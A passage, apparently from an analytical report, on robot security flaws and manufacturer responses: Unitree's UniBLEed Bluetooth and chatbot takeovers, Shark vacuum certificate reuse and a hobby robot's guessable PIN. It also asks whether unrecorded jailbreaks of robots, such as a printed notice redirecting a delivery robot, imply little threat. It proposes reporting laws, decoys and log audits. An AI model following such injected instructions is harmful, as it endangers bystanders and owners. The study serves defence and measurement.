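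Unitree also told him that it would probably leave the first flaw open in the EDU version of the robot because that version is meant for research. Customers who buy it want to run their own programs on it, so fixing the flaw might remove something they paid for. A manufacturer can therefore take a flaw seriously, reproduce it within two weeks and still decide not to fix it on some models.

A good response to one flaw doesn't show that the rest of a product is secure. CVE-2026-1442 is a flaw in Unitree's firmware updates, which are how fixes reach the robots. According to INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, it apparently affected everything Unitree was selling on 26 February, two days after the Go2 patch, although nobody had publicly documented a way to insert an altered update into the process.

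*The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, May 2026) describes a demonstration by Benn Jordan in which the Wi-Fi setup of a Unitree robot dog again allowed him to run commands. This would be evidence of a failed repair only if the robot's firmware was supposed to contain the fix, because an old flaw can keep working for years on a robot whose owner hasn't updated it.

### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid and published the results on 27 August 2026 under the name UniBLEed. He found two ways to take full control of the G1 EDU. The first used a fault in the software behind the robot's AI chatbot, and the second began over Bluetooth. Neither required him to jailbreak the chatbot, so even the first was a conventional compromise.

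The Bluetooth attack partly depended on Unitree's cloud service, which gave any logged-in customer a robot's secret key without checking whether they owned it. Unitree added the ownership check between 1 July and 6 August, according to Laflamme's timeline, quoted in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026). *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) dates the change to July. Laflamme says the check stops the attack as he demonstrated it. But someone with access to the owner's account, or with a key obtained earlier, could still have used the remaining flaws.

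Fixing the robot itself took longer. The day after publication, The Hacker News could not find any firmware version Unitree had confirmed as safe. On 2 September the Russian security magazine Хакер reported that patches for most of the flaws were ready, but that Unitree hadn't said whether owners could get them. Owners probably could by then, since Modern Robotics & A.I. reports, citing Laflamme, that Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it reportedly blocks the attack. Laflamme had not checked the firmware himself, so the fix still had no independent confirmation in early December.

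The sources also disagree about the bounty. In the timeline that Paganini quotes, Unitree paid $5,000 on 6 August, with $4,000 for the Bluetooth attack and $1,000 for the attack through the chatbot software. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives a total of $6,700 in December. Unitree may have paid another $1,700 after 6 August, or the larger figure may include other findings. For these two attacks, the itemised $5,000 is better supported.

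Others published the formal warnings. VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 BLE GATT RCE via WiFi Provisioning Stack* rates the Bluetooth flaw 7.7 out of 10 and lists every G1 EDU firmware version up to 1.5.2 as affected. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), dated the day Laflamme published, gives the same description. An owner who read only these notices in August would have known the robot had a serious flaw, but not which update to install.

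### Vacuum cleaners, a military robot dog and factory arms

A flaw in SharkNinja's robot vacuums could have affected far more machines. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that a digital certificate taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to send commands to others in the same cloud region. He tested this on two of his own vacuums. While monitoring one region for a day, he also saw the kind of reply associated with the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers. That count indicates how many machines might have been exposed, but it doesn't measure attacks.

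SharkNinja says it has completely addressed the problem, and the researcher dates the patch to 20 July 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the company made the change in its cloud service, so owners had nothing to install, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

Three Spanish researchers found flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. In the worst case, anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could steer it, watch through its cameras and trigger its emergency stop without a password. According to INCIBE's advisory, no solution has been reported. Ghost Robotics might have given its customers an update privately, which would be less surprising for a military supplier than for a maker of vacuum cleaners.

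In 2026, Universal Robots fixed the flaw in its factory arms that could be exploited without logging in, with software version 5.25.1. Unlike owners of Shark robots, its customers have to install the fix themselves, so a factory that postpones the update to avoid stopping production remains vulnerable.

The table shows how far each response went. A dash means the published accounts above leave open whether that step happened.

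| Case | Acknowledged | Reproduced by the maker | Fixed | Public advisory or record | Independent retest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go2 jailbreak, 2024 | Draft shared, reply not described | – | – | – | – |
| UniPwn, 2025 | Some discussion | – | Not by 20 September 2025 | CVE record, 26 September | – |
| G1 data transfers, 2025 | Initial exchange, then silence | – | – | – | – |
| First Go2 flaw | Within a day | 10 November 2025 | Apparently claimed in December; unlikely on EDU models | CVE record | Finders did not retest |
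| Second Go2 flaw | Yes | 18 November 2025 | V1.1.13, 24 February 2026 | CVE record | – |
| UniBLEed, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Cloud by 6 August; firmware on 1 September | VulnCheck and INCIBE | Finder has not checked the firmware |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Yes | – | 20 July, in the cloud | – | – |
| Vision 60, 2026 | – | – | None reported | INCIBE | – |
| Universal Robots arms, 2026 | – | – | Version 5.25.1 | CVE record | – |

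Most of the Unitree entries rely on accounts from the people who found the flaws. Makris and Finisterre were frustrated with the company, while Laflamme got on well with its staff and received a bounty. These experiences are no reason to doubt the dates they gave, but Unitree might describe the same period differently.

The jailbreak row has the fewest entries, partly because a jailbreak can't be tied to a software version that introduced the flaw or one that fixed it, so there is less to put in an advisory.

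### Does silence mean that a flaw is serious?

Unitree has reacted very differently to reports of similar flaws, which suggests that a company's silence is not a reliable sign that it has something to hide. The UniPwn report led to months of fruitless contact, while Unitree answered the report of the Go2 flaws of October 2025 within a day. Severity can't explain the difference, because both reports described flaws that gave an attacker full control of a robot, which is about as serious as a software flaw in a robot can be.

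By the second report, UniPwn had been in the news, and Unitree had an address for security reports and was about to open its response centre. The researchers were also different, and may have been easier to deal with. With so few cases, we can't say how much each factor contributed, but each is a more plausible explanation than a change in the danger.

Unitree's public replies improved much more than the time owners had to wait for a fix. UniPwn was still unpatched 129 days after the researchers' first dated attempt to contact the company. The patch for the second Go2 flaw came 113 days after Laflamme and his colleague submitted their evidence.

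How much a company's silence reveals about a flaw depends on which reports it usually ignores. If a hypothetical company without security staff leaves 60% of reports unanswered, whatever they are about, its silence has a likelihood ratio of one and so reveals nothing about the flaw. If a hypothetical well-organised company ignores 20% of reports about trivial flaws and only 2% of reports about serious ones, its silence favours the trivial explanation by a ratio of 10. Silence suggests a serious flaw only if a company is more likely to ignore a serious report than a trivial one. That could happen if lawyers forbid engineers to discuss anything that might end in court, though none of the cases in the table shows it.

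A manufacturer's silence towards reporters is even weaker evidence of how it is handling a flaw. On 28 August 2026, The Hacker News was still waiting for Unitree to answer its question about which firmware was safe. By then Unitree had changed its cloud service, paid Laflamme and prepared most of the patches, and it released the new firmware four days later. If the makers of the robots in the 2024 jailbreak study had refused to speak to any journalists, they could have been working on the problem or ignoring it.

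Another reason to expect no reply to a jailbreak report is that the robot maker and the model's supplier may each consider it the other's responsibility.

### Does a quick patch mean that the threat is real?

A patch is fairly good evidence that a flaw exists, because companies seldom repair what they believe works. It is much weaker evidence that attackers are using the flaw or soon will. In the formula for expected harm, reproducing an attack helps to measure *s* but not *a*, the number of attempts per robot. SharkNinja, for example, patched a flaw with no reported criminal use, as a responsible company should.

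The effort each fix required probably best explains how quickly it arrived. In the UniBLEed case, both fixes involved the same finder, the same robot and the same possible outcome, complete control of a G1. Unitree added the ownership check to its cloud service between 26 and 62 days before it released the firmware. The check protected every robot as soon as it went live, while the firmware had to work on machines that were already in use. According to *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026), the company's founder says it has produced between 10,000 and 20,000 G1s since May 2024, though not all of them are the EDU version.

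A comparison between companies also suggests that manufacturers don't fix the most physically dangerous flaws first. The vacuum cleaner had a published fix in July, but the Vision 60, a more dangerous robot dog, had none in December. The two companies have little in common, so this one comparison can't settle the question, but it fits the idea that a cloud service is easier to repair than software on customers' machines.

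Publicity can also affect the timing of a fix. Unitree learned on 20 February when the Go2 flaws would be published and released a patch on 24 February, three days before the findings appeared. The G1 firmware arrived five days after UniBLEed became public. Researchers set deadlines because they expect companies to work faster towards one. In both cases, however, Unitree had already been working on the problem for weeks or months, so the deadline may have affected only the release date.

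Unitree also had financial reasons to avoid bad headlines. Laflamme notes that in February it was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai at a valuation of about 50 billion yuan ($7 billion). By October the shares were trading, and Chinese media reported that they rose more than 17% in a day after the company announced a conference. A company whose value can change that much on such news has a reason to fix an embarrassing flaw even if it thinks nobody will exploit it. There is no direct evidence that investors influenced any of these patches.

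Legal pressure is harder to assess because it could either speed up or slow down a manufacturer's response. Libero's *Robot umanoidi cinesi nelle aziende europee* mentions the EU's NIS2 directive, Cyber Resilience Act and AI Act, and says it remains unclear how responsibility is divided among a foreign manufacturer, the local firm that installs a robot and the business that uses it. A manufacturer might patch quickly to avoid a dispute over liability, or it might leave the problem to the installer.

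An expensive response to a disclosed flaw would be stronger evidence that the manufacturer expects real attacks than a quick one. Suppose a robot maker would add a line to a system prompt 95% of the time if it believed strangers were about to jailbreak its robots, and 80% of the time if it only wanted to satisfy a researcher. The new line would then be only about 1.2 times as likely in the first case as in the second. Withdrawing spoken movement commands from a product on sale would annoy customers and cost money. If the maker would do that 30% of the time in the first case and 3% in the second, the withdrawal would be 10 times as likely in the first case.

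A fix that no researcher had asked for would be even more interesting, because manufacturers can see logs that outsiders can't. If a manufacturer suddenly limited voice control to recognised speakers, with no outside report and no publication on the way, it might have seen people trying to misuse its robots. But companies also make such changes for ordinary reasons, such as a television that keeps setting off the robot, so nobody could count the change as evidence until the company explained it.

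### A response that would help settle the dispute

The manufacturer of a jailbroken robot could reproduce the attack on a current robot with its safety layers on and publish the results. It would then say what it changed, give the version number, and let the person who found the flaw try again with new wordings.

Sceptics would have a good argument if several companies declined to change the model and explained that an independent brake had stopped every dangerous movement, because outsiders could check that explanation. An unexplained refusal would not support the sceptics, since a company might refuse because it lacks the staff to fix the flaw.

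A manufacturer's advisory that strangers had tried to jailbreak its customers' robots, with the number of attempts, would be good evidence of a present danger. Even a few attempts would provide the first direct information about *a*. The next best evidence would be a manufacturer that stopped selling a feature until it had added a safety layer the model could not switch off, and published test results showing the feature was dangerous without it.

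Response times could also help if a company published them separately for jailbreaks and conventional flaws that cause the same movement. Suppose it reproduced network takeovers in two weeks but took six months to reproduce spoken attacks that sent the robot through the same forbidden door. The company would evidently be treating jailbreaks as less urgent. To judge whether it had good reason, an outsider would need to know who handled the reports and whether anyone tried the spoken attack on a robot before giving it low priority.

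## What the lack of recorded attacks shows

None of the well-known robot incidents of 2024 to 2026 passes all five tests for an attack in the wild. Sceptics can treat this as evidence, because if strangers were able and willing to talk robots into doing harm, somebody would probably have caught a stranger doing so by now. Historians call this an argument from silence, and they generally accept it only if the record keepers would have known about the missing event and recorded it.

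For robot jailbreaks, the argument has three premises:

1. If the threat were realistic, it would already have produced attacks.
2. If there had been attacks, public records would contain them.
3. Public records contain few attacks or none.

The third premise fits what people have found so far, although a systematic search could still find a case. The first premise depends on how many robots strangers have been able to talk to, and the second depends on how likely an attack is to be publicly recorded.

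A few years without a recorded attack can be consistent with even an alarming forecast. Recorded Future calls it almost certain that a major physical incident involving a hacked or misused robot, whatever the method, will happen within the next decade. If "almost certain" means 95% and the risk is the same every year, the chance of such an incident in any one year is about 26%, so about three years in four would pass without one.

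### Robots that strangers could have talked to

Buyers installed about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Counterpoint's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, and IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026) gives the firm's third-quarter figure as more than 16,000. TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a lower count for the first half of the year, about 19,100.

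Most of these machines are so new that they have had little time to attract an attacker. The useful measure is the robot-year, meaning one robot in use for one year. If shipments were even within each period and every robot stayed in use, a robot from 2025 had been working for 1.25 years on average by the end of September 2026, one from the first half of 2026 for six months, and one from the third quarter for six weeks:

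16,000 × 1.25 + 22,000 × 0.5 + 16,000 × 0.125 = 33,000 robot-years

Robot dogs have been on sale for longer. China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports that Unitree sold 33,294 four-legged robots and 5,632 humanoids between 2023 and 2025, according to the company's prospectus. These figures exclude 2026 and all other makers. The closest figure for 2026 is a customs count of more than 10,000 "intelligent biomimetic robots" exported from China in the first half of the year, a category that probably includes both robot dogs and humanoids.

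Most of these robots are rarely around strangers who could give them orders. Jiemian's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts* says most of Unitree's robot dogs went to research, education and consumers. ChinaTalk's *Unitree Goes Public* (2026) reports that buyers outside universities mostly want the robots "for show", in shops, at tourist sites and on stage. An audience has little chance to jailbreak a humanoid that performs a fixed dance behind a rope, and the people around a robot in a university laboratory are mainly those who program it.

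Counterpoint's breakdown for the first half of 2026 also supports this. Entertainment, performance, research and the production of training data accounted for more than 60% of humanoids. About 19% went into service and guidance, which involve talking to strangers. TechNode reported that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments. That seems to conflict with Counterpoint's figures, but the two firms may define their categories differently, since a theme park is also a commercial customer.

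If service robots accounted for 19% of the 33,000 robot-years, strangers could talk to a robot during about 6,300 of them. The true figure is probably lower, because the service share seems to have grown only recently. IT Home reports that robots serving the public in parks, shops and similar places accounted for most of the growth in the third quarter. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in the Chimelong theme parks by the end of 2026.

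The biggest unknown is how many of these robots let a language model control their movement. Unitree told investors in March 2026 that products such as the G1 contained mature language models, but that it had not yet put its own general-purpose robot model into products on a large scale. A G1 may use a language model to chat with visitors while a remote control or a fixed program controls all its movements.

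Suppose, as a guess, that the model could order movement in half of the service humanoids, which leaves about 3,000 robot-years. At the invented rate used earlier, one attempted jailbreak a year for every hundred robots, strangers would have made about 30 attempts. If 45% of those attempts produced the forbidden movement, about 14 would have succeeded. At one attempt a year for every ten thousand robots, the expected number of attempts would be 0.3.

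The first premise is therefore reasonable for common attacks but weak for rare ones. Adding robot dogs would raise the totals, but most belong to researchers and other owners, whose misuse of their own machines wouldn't count as an attack in the wild.

The number of robots could soon grow enough to change this. TechNode projects 500,000 humanoid shipments in 2030, and IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts more than 510,000. A fleet of 500,000 would accumulate more robot-years in a month than all the humanoids shipped from the start of 2025 had by September 2026. At an attack rate of 0.01% a year, there would have been about three attacks so far among all the humanoids counted above, but there would be 50 a year in that fleet. However, Counterpoint expects logistics, manufacturing and car making to account for 72% of installations in 2027. If that happens, the share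 of robots that take orders from strangers may fall as the total rises.

Some attackers also don't need a jailbreak, so a robot can be attacked without producing any record of a jailbreak. Failure First tested a PiCar-X, a small hobby robot set up as a companion for a seven-year-old and controlled by Anthropic's model Claude. The model refused every injection the testers tried, even when they claimed to be the robot's owner. They then guessed the PIN of the robot's control interface, 1234, and within a minute they had read the child's conversations and restarted the robot. They could also have driven it if the owner had enabled movement.

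The testers' attack shows how easily a real attack could go unnoticed. The robot went offline for about 30 seconds, which most families would take for a glitch. But the testers used their own hardware, and one robot with a very weak PIN is little evidence about commercial products.

### How an attack could go unrecorded

The recording probability is the chance that an attack that has happened is noticed, correctly identified and entered in a public record. Suppose a visitor's printed notice sends the delivery robot into the chemistry laboratory. The attack could be counted only if someone noticed the robot's detour, recognised that the notice had caused it, and reported it publicly.

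First, somebody has to notice the attack. A robot that enters the laboratory at night and comes out again, or photographs a desk on a stranger's orders, may leave no trace. A robot that knocks over a shelf in front of the staff is much harder to miss.

Next, somebody has to work out that words caused the robot's movement. If the visitor took the notice down, the only evidence left might be in the camera images or the model's input. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analysed, no component keeps tamper-evident logs of these. Where logs exist, the manufacturer may hold them and may have no reason to check them. If a robot sends its data to outside servers, as the Unitree G1 reportedly did, its owner could know less about an incident than its manufacturer.

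Without logs, people will usually blame a malfunction, because malfunctions are more common than attacks and don't require a culprit. Databases can also include incidents whose cause is unknown. The OECD, for example, listed the fight in the Russian shop as an AI incident without establishing what controlled the robot. When the American cybersecurity agency CISA reports no known exploitation of a flaw, as it did for the Universal Robots arms, the value of that statement also depends on whether anyone would have noticed an attack.

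Then somebody has to report the attack. The building's manager might tell only the robot's maker, whose reporting form may be designed for software flaws and whose bug bounty may exclude jailbreaks. Lawyers on both sides could advise against putting anything in writing, particularly if somebody was hurt, and an injured person who settles a claim may have to agree not to discuss it. A hotel also has a reason to keep quiet, since guests might not want to stay where a robot takes orders from anyone.

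Outside researchers could find some of these cases, but investigating other people's robots is legally risky. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't stop a company from suing. Anyone may speak to a robot in a hotel lobby, but it is much less clear whether they may spend an afternoon trying to make it misbehave. Careful researchers therefore buy a robot and test it at home, which won't uncover attacks by strangers.

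Finally, an editor or a database has to accept the report and describe the cause in a way that a later search can find.

Because all these steps must succeed, the recording probability is a product. Here is an invented example. Somebody notices half of the attacks, correctly identifies 30% of those, and reports half of the identified ones outside the company. A public database then records 60% of the reports in a form that a researcher could recognise:

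0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.045

The record would include about 4.5% of attacks, even though no single step is very unlikely to succeed. Requiring companies to report every attack they identify would double that share to 9%. Better logs that raised correct identification from 30% to 90% would instead triple it to 13.5%. Both changes together would raise it to 27%.

The chance that an attack is recorded also varies a great deal between kinds of attack. Bystanders film almost anything strange that a humanoid does, and a video of one hitting a shopper can spread worldwide in a day. Such an attack is most likely to go unrecorded because nobody identifies it as a jailbreak, since the video rarely shows what the model was told. A quiet attack, such as using a robot to watch a colleague, can be missed at every step. The lack of recorded attacks is therefore stronger evidence about public violence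 than about spying.

### Two invented examples

Suppose that language-model-controlled robots have accumulated 10,000 robot-years in places where strangers can reach them, and that nobody has recorded an attack. If attacks happen at a rate *λ* per robot-year and each has a recording probability *r*, the expected number of records is 10,000 × *λ* × *r*. By the zero-event bound, seeing none puts this number below about 3, so:

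*λ* < 3 / (10,000 × *r*)

If every attack is recorded, the attack rate is below 0.03% a year. If only one in twenty is recorded, the upper limit rises to 0.6%. For a fleet of 10,000 robots, these limits are equivalent to three and 60 attacks a year.

The second limit is too loose to rule out the earlier example of 10,000 robots, in which strangers caused 45 forbidden movements and 0.9 harmful events a year. If one in twenty forbidden movements were recorded, those 45 would produce 2.25 records on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 11%.

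The other example compares two hypotheses. Someone who considers the threat realistic expects 20 attacks in the period, while a sceptic expects 0.2. If attacks are independent, the chance of no records is *e*⁻²⁰ʳ on the first view and *e*⁻⁰·²ʳ on the second, so silence favours the sceptic by this likelihood ratio:

*e*⁻⁰·²ʳ / *e*⁻²⁰ʳ = *e*¹⁹·⁸ʳ

The table shows how both results change with the recording probability:

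| Recording probability | Highest attack rate compatible with no records in 10,000 robot-years | Likelihood ratio in favour of the sceptic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 3% a year | 1.2 |
| 5% | 0.6% a year | 2.7 |
| 20% | 0.15% a year | 52 |
| 50% | 0.06% a year | About 20,000 |
| 90% | 0.033% a year | About 55 million |

At one in twenty, the lack of recorded attacks is weak evidence. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely would now give the sceptic's view a probability of about 73%. Someone who began 80% sure that the threat was realistic would still be about 60% sure.

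Nobody knows the recording probability well enough to justify the ratio of 55 million that results from setting it at nine in ten. Suppose a sceptic is 90% sure that the probability is nine in ten and allows a 10% chance that it is one in twenty. Averaged over the two possibilities, the chance of no recorded attacks is 3.7% if 20 attacks were expected and 85% if 0.2 were. The ratio drops to about 23, which is still useful evidence. Almost all of the uncertainty now comes from how good the records are, and checking them would reduce it more than waiting another year without a recorded attack.

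Both examples also assume that each attack is missed or found independently of the others. If every database lacks a category for jailbreaks, or one manufacturer holds the logs for half the robots, many attacks can be missed for the same reason, and even if there are many, none may come to light.

### Which reporting laws would help

Several laws require companies to report incidents, but lawmakers wrote them for hacked software, workplace injuries, defective products and car crashes. A jailbreak can make a robot follow an instruction it should refuse, even if the rest of its software works as its developers intended. Whether the company must report this depends on how each law defines a reportable incident.

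| Duty | Date | What triggers a report | Would a jailbreak without a software flaw count? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 | The manufacturer learns of an actively exploited vulnerability or a severe security incident | Probably, if an outsider did it without the owner's permission |
| EU Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer finds that a machine presents a risk | Only if it reveals a safety risk in the machine |
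| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | A serious incident, such as death or serious harm to health | Yes, if the robot's AI counts as high-risk |
| US workplace rules | In force | A worker's death, hospital admission, amputation or loss of an eye | Yes, whatever the cause |
| US consumer-product rules | In force | Signs of a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Possibly |
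| US automated-vehicle order | Since 2021 | Certain crashes on public roads with automation in use | Yes, but only for road vehicles |

The reporting duty in the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with digital parts, is the newest one already in force and comes closest to what is needed. According to Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026), a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about an exploited vulnerability or severe incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available for a vulnerability, or a month after the 72-hour notification for a severe incident.

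The law's definitions, which a related European Union regulation (2026) repeats, may be broad enough to cover jailbreaks. A vulnerability is a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw", so a model's tendency to follow instructions on a taped-up notice could qualify as a susceptibility even if the code has no errors. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor used it without the system owner's permission.

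A visitor who uses a notice to send the delivery robot into the laboratory probably meets this definition, but an owner who talks his own robot into spying on a neighbour does not. The authorised employee is harder to classify, because the building's owner allowed him to give the robot orders but not that one. The word "malicious" could also exclude a teenager who only wanted a funny video.

A severe incident can also trigger reporting, even if the manufacturer hasn't identified a vulnerability. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* (2026) explains that severe incidents are events that harm, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions. A robot's control over where it goes is surely an important function, though no regulator or court seems to have applied this definition to a jailbreak.

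The duty's main weakness is that it begins only once the manufacturer knows of an event. According to Mondaq, a company is aware of an event once an initial assessment has made it reasonably certain. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) adds that a customer's complaint or a news report can start the reporting period, but that manufacturers don't have to search their older products for attacks. A company that keeps no prompt logs will rarely be reasonably certain of a jailbreak, so it will rarely have to report one.

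The public may not see the reports either. They go to national response teams and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the April regulation covers cases where a team may withhold details because they would be enough to recreate the attack. A jailbreak report could easily qualify, since the attack consists of the wording of a prompt. *Vulnerability Coordination* (2024), an academic analysis of the Act, compares its "actively exploited" category with the "known exploited vulnerabilities" used in the United States. One practical difference for outsiders is that the US government publishes its list.

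For now, the Act makes it more likely that an authority will hear about an attack, but does less to help researchers count attacks. ENISA must report on trends every two years, and even one line on robots and language models would be valuable. Help Net Security notes that the platform will accept voluntary reports of near misses only in a later phase. Those near misses would include jailbreaks interrupted by an emergency stop.

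The EU Machinery Regulation could improve logs, but it may not produce records of jailbreaks. From 20 January 2027, new machines must collect evidence of interventions in their safety-relevant software. A jailbreak doesn't change the software, so a machine could comply without recording what the attacker said to it. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, and it requires manufacturers to inform the authorities when a machine presents a risk, but it doesn't set up a count of attacks.

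The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems would do more to identify causes. They require automatic logs, which providers and users must normally keep for at least six months. Providers must also report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or within 10 if somebody died. The duty to report depends on the harm, not on whether the system had a flaw. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules, so they won't improve the record before the end of 2027. Even then, the planner for a robot that carries parcels around an office may not count as high-risk, and providers wouldn't have to report a robot that hits someone without seriously hurting them.

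American employers must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration within eight hours, and a hospital admission, an amputation or the loss of an eye within 24. The rules cover injuries caused by any kind of robot. Employers don't need to know why the robot moved, so the reports are a good record of serious injuries but a poor record of their causes. If a jailbroken robot broke a chemist's arm and she spent the night in hospital, the report might say only that a robot struck her. A visitor's injury wouldn't appear at all, because the rules protect workers.

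Manufacturers and sellers of household robots must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a hazardous defect or an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. Such a risk must be reported even if the product has no defect, so a humanoid that guests can talk into hitting people might qualify. A company could argue that it isn't at fault for deliberate misuse by the owner. The law restricts what the commission may publish from company reports, but consumers can file their own in its public database, SaferProducts.gov.

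Crash reporting for automated vehicles is the closest existing model for reporting robot incidents. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report certain crashes in which automation was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, and it publishes the data. Companies must report these crashes whether or not anyone has found a fault. If a car crashed because its model followed a misleading sign, like those in the CHAI tests, the crash would therefore be reported if it was serious enough, although someone would still have to discover the sign. A crash involving the delivery robot would not be reported, because that robot never drives on a road.

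A similar order for robots in public places could require companies to report every time a robot touches someone with more than a set force, and to include the model's input from the previous 30 seconds. Most of the reports would describe accidents. But companies would no longer have to suspect an attack before reporting it, and most attacks probably go unrecorded now because nobody suspects them.

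### Decoy robots

Researchers could use honeypots to look for attacks without waiting for companies to report them. In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy system that nobody has a legitimate reason to attack, so almost any attempt against it is informative. A robot honeypot could take two forms.

The cheaper kind of decoy exists only online. It looks like the control page of a real robot, with a login, a camera feed and a box for giving orders in plain language, but the commands move a simulated machine. If the decoy has both a weak password and a model that can be jailbroken, it can directly test the argument that attackers have easier alternatives to jailbreaking. If 200 intruders found it and 198 used the password to take over the motors, the sceptics would be right about attackers who come through the internet, but the result would provide no evidence about people standing in front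 of a robot.

For those, researchers need a physical decoy. With the owner's agreement, they would place a real robot in a lobby or shopping centre and record everything people say and show to it. The robot would be light and slow, and its language model would control only a simulated copy of its more dangerous functions. For example, if a visitor told it to block the fire exit, it might agree aloud but would not move.

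Because a decoy records nearly every attempt, 500 decoys running for a year without recording one would put the rate of attempts below about 0.6% per robot per year. Getting the same limit from ordinary robots would take 10,000 robot-years without a recorded attack, if one attack in twenty were recorded. The decoy limit also covers failed attempts, whereas the public record can mostly show only attacks that worked. But 500 humanoids would cost millions of dollars, so a first study would probably use cheaper robots or far fewer of them. With 50 decoys, a year without a recorded attempt would only put the rate below 6%.

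Attempts are probably common enough for a small study to find some, if rude or silly ones count. Sorting them would be difficult, because researchers would have to distinguish a child who tells the robot to kick his brother from an adult who returns three times with different wordings. They should also report attempts per thousand conversations, because more people encounter a decoy in a railway station in a day than a robot in an office in a month.

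The law may require a sign saying that a decoy robot records conversations, which would deter some attackers. A decoy also would not attract someone who wants to hurt a particular person, because that attacker needs the robot in the victim's home or workplace. A decoy network would therefore measure pranks and casual malice fairly well but miss nearly all targeted attacks.

### Independent audits of fleet logs

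There are more real robots than anyone could afford to deploy as decoys, and some of their makers may already store the conversations. AgiBot plans to deploy 1,000 theme-park robots, which thousands of strangers would talk to. An independent auditor with access to their logs could examine 1,000 robot-years of operation each year. If the audit caught every attack and found none, the attack rate there would be below 0.3% a year, half the limit from the much larger fleet in the invented example.

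No one could read every conversation, so the auditor would start with software that flags refused requests, repeated rewordings of the same request, and text in camera images that looks like an instruction. People would read the flagged cases, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many attacks the software missed. They would then check each case against the action log to see whether the robot moved. The auditor could publish the numbers of attempts, forbidden orders, completed movements and injuries. These would supply every factor in the formula for expected harm except the number of robots, without revealing any prompts.

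An audit can also measure the recording probability, which otherwise remains a guess. With the operator's consent, testers would stage harmless jailbreaks on randomly chosen robots without telling the staff or the analysts, then count how many appeared in the staff's reports, the manufacturer's files and the audit. If staff reported 2 of 40 staged attacks, their estimated recording probability would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.6% to 17%. That range is wide, but it would rule out a probability of 90%. If the audit found 32 of the 40, its recording probability would be about 80%, and its limit for 1,000 robot-years with no recorded attacks would rise from 0.3% to just under 0.4%.

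The audit would produce useful evidence whatever it found. Ten genuine attempts in 1,000 robot-years would put the rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.8% a year, and would show that strangers do try to jailbreak working robots. If the robots also carried out several of the orders, it would be hard to argue that the threat exists only in the laboratory, even if nobody was hurt. The argument from silence would be strongest if audits of several companies' fleets found most of the staged attacks but no genuine attempts. As with red-team results, the companies would have to commit to publishing the findings before they saw them.

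The main difficulty is getting access to the logs, which contain trade secrets and the voices of people who never agreed to take part in a study. At a theme park, a notice can inform visitors, and an auditor could delete the recordings after counting. Data from homes is much more sensitive. The hobby robot that Failure First tested stored a child's name, age and conversations, as well as which family members were out, and few parents would share that with an auditor. Audits will probably begin in public places, where bystanders already film robots, and reach homes last, even though a robot used for spying in a home is the least likely to appear in any other record.
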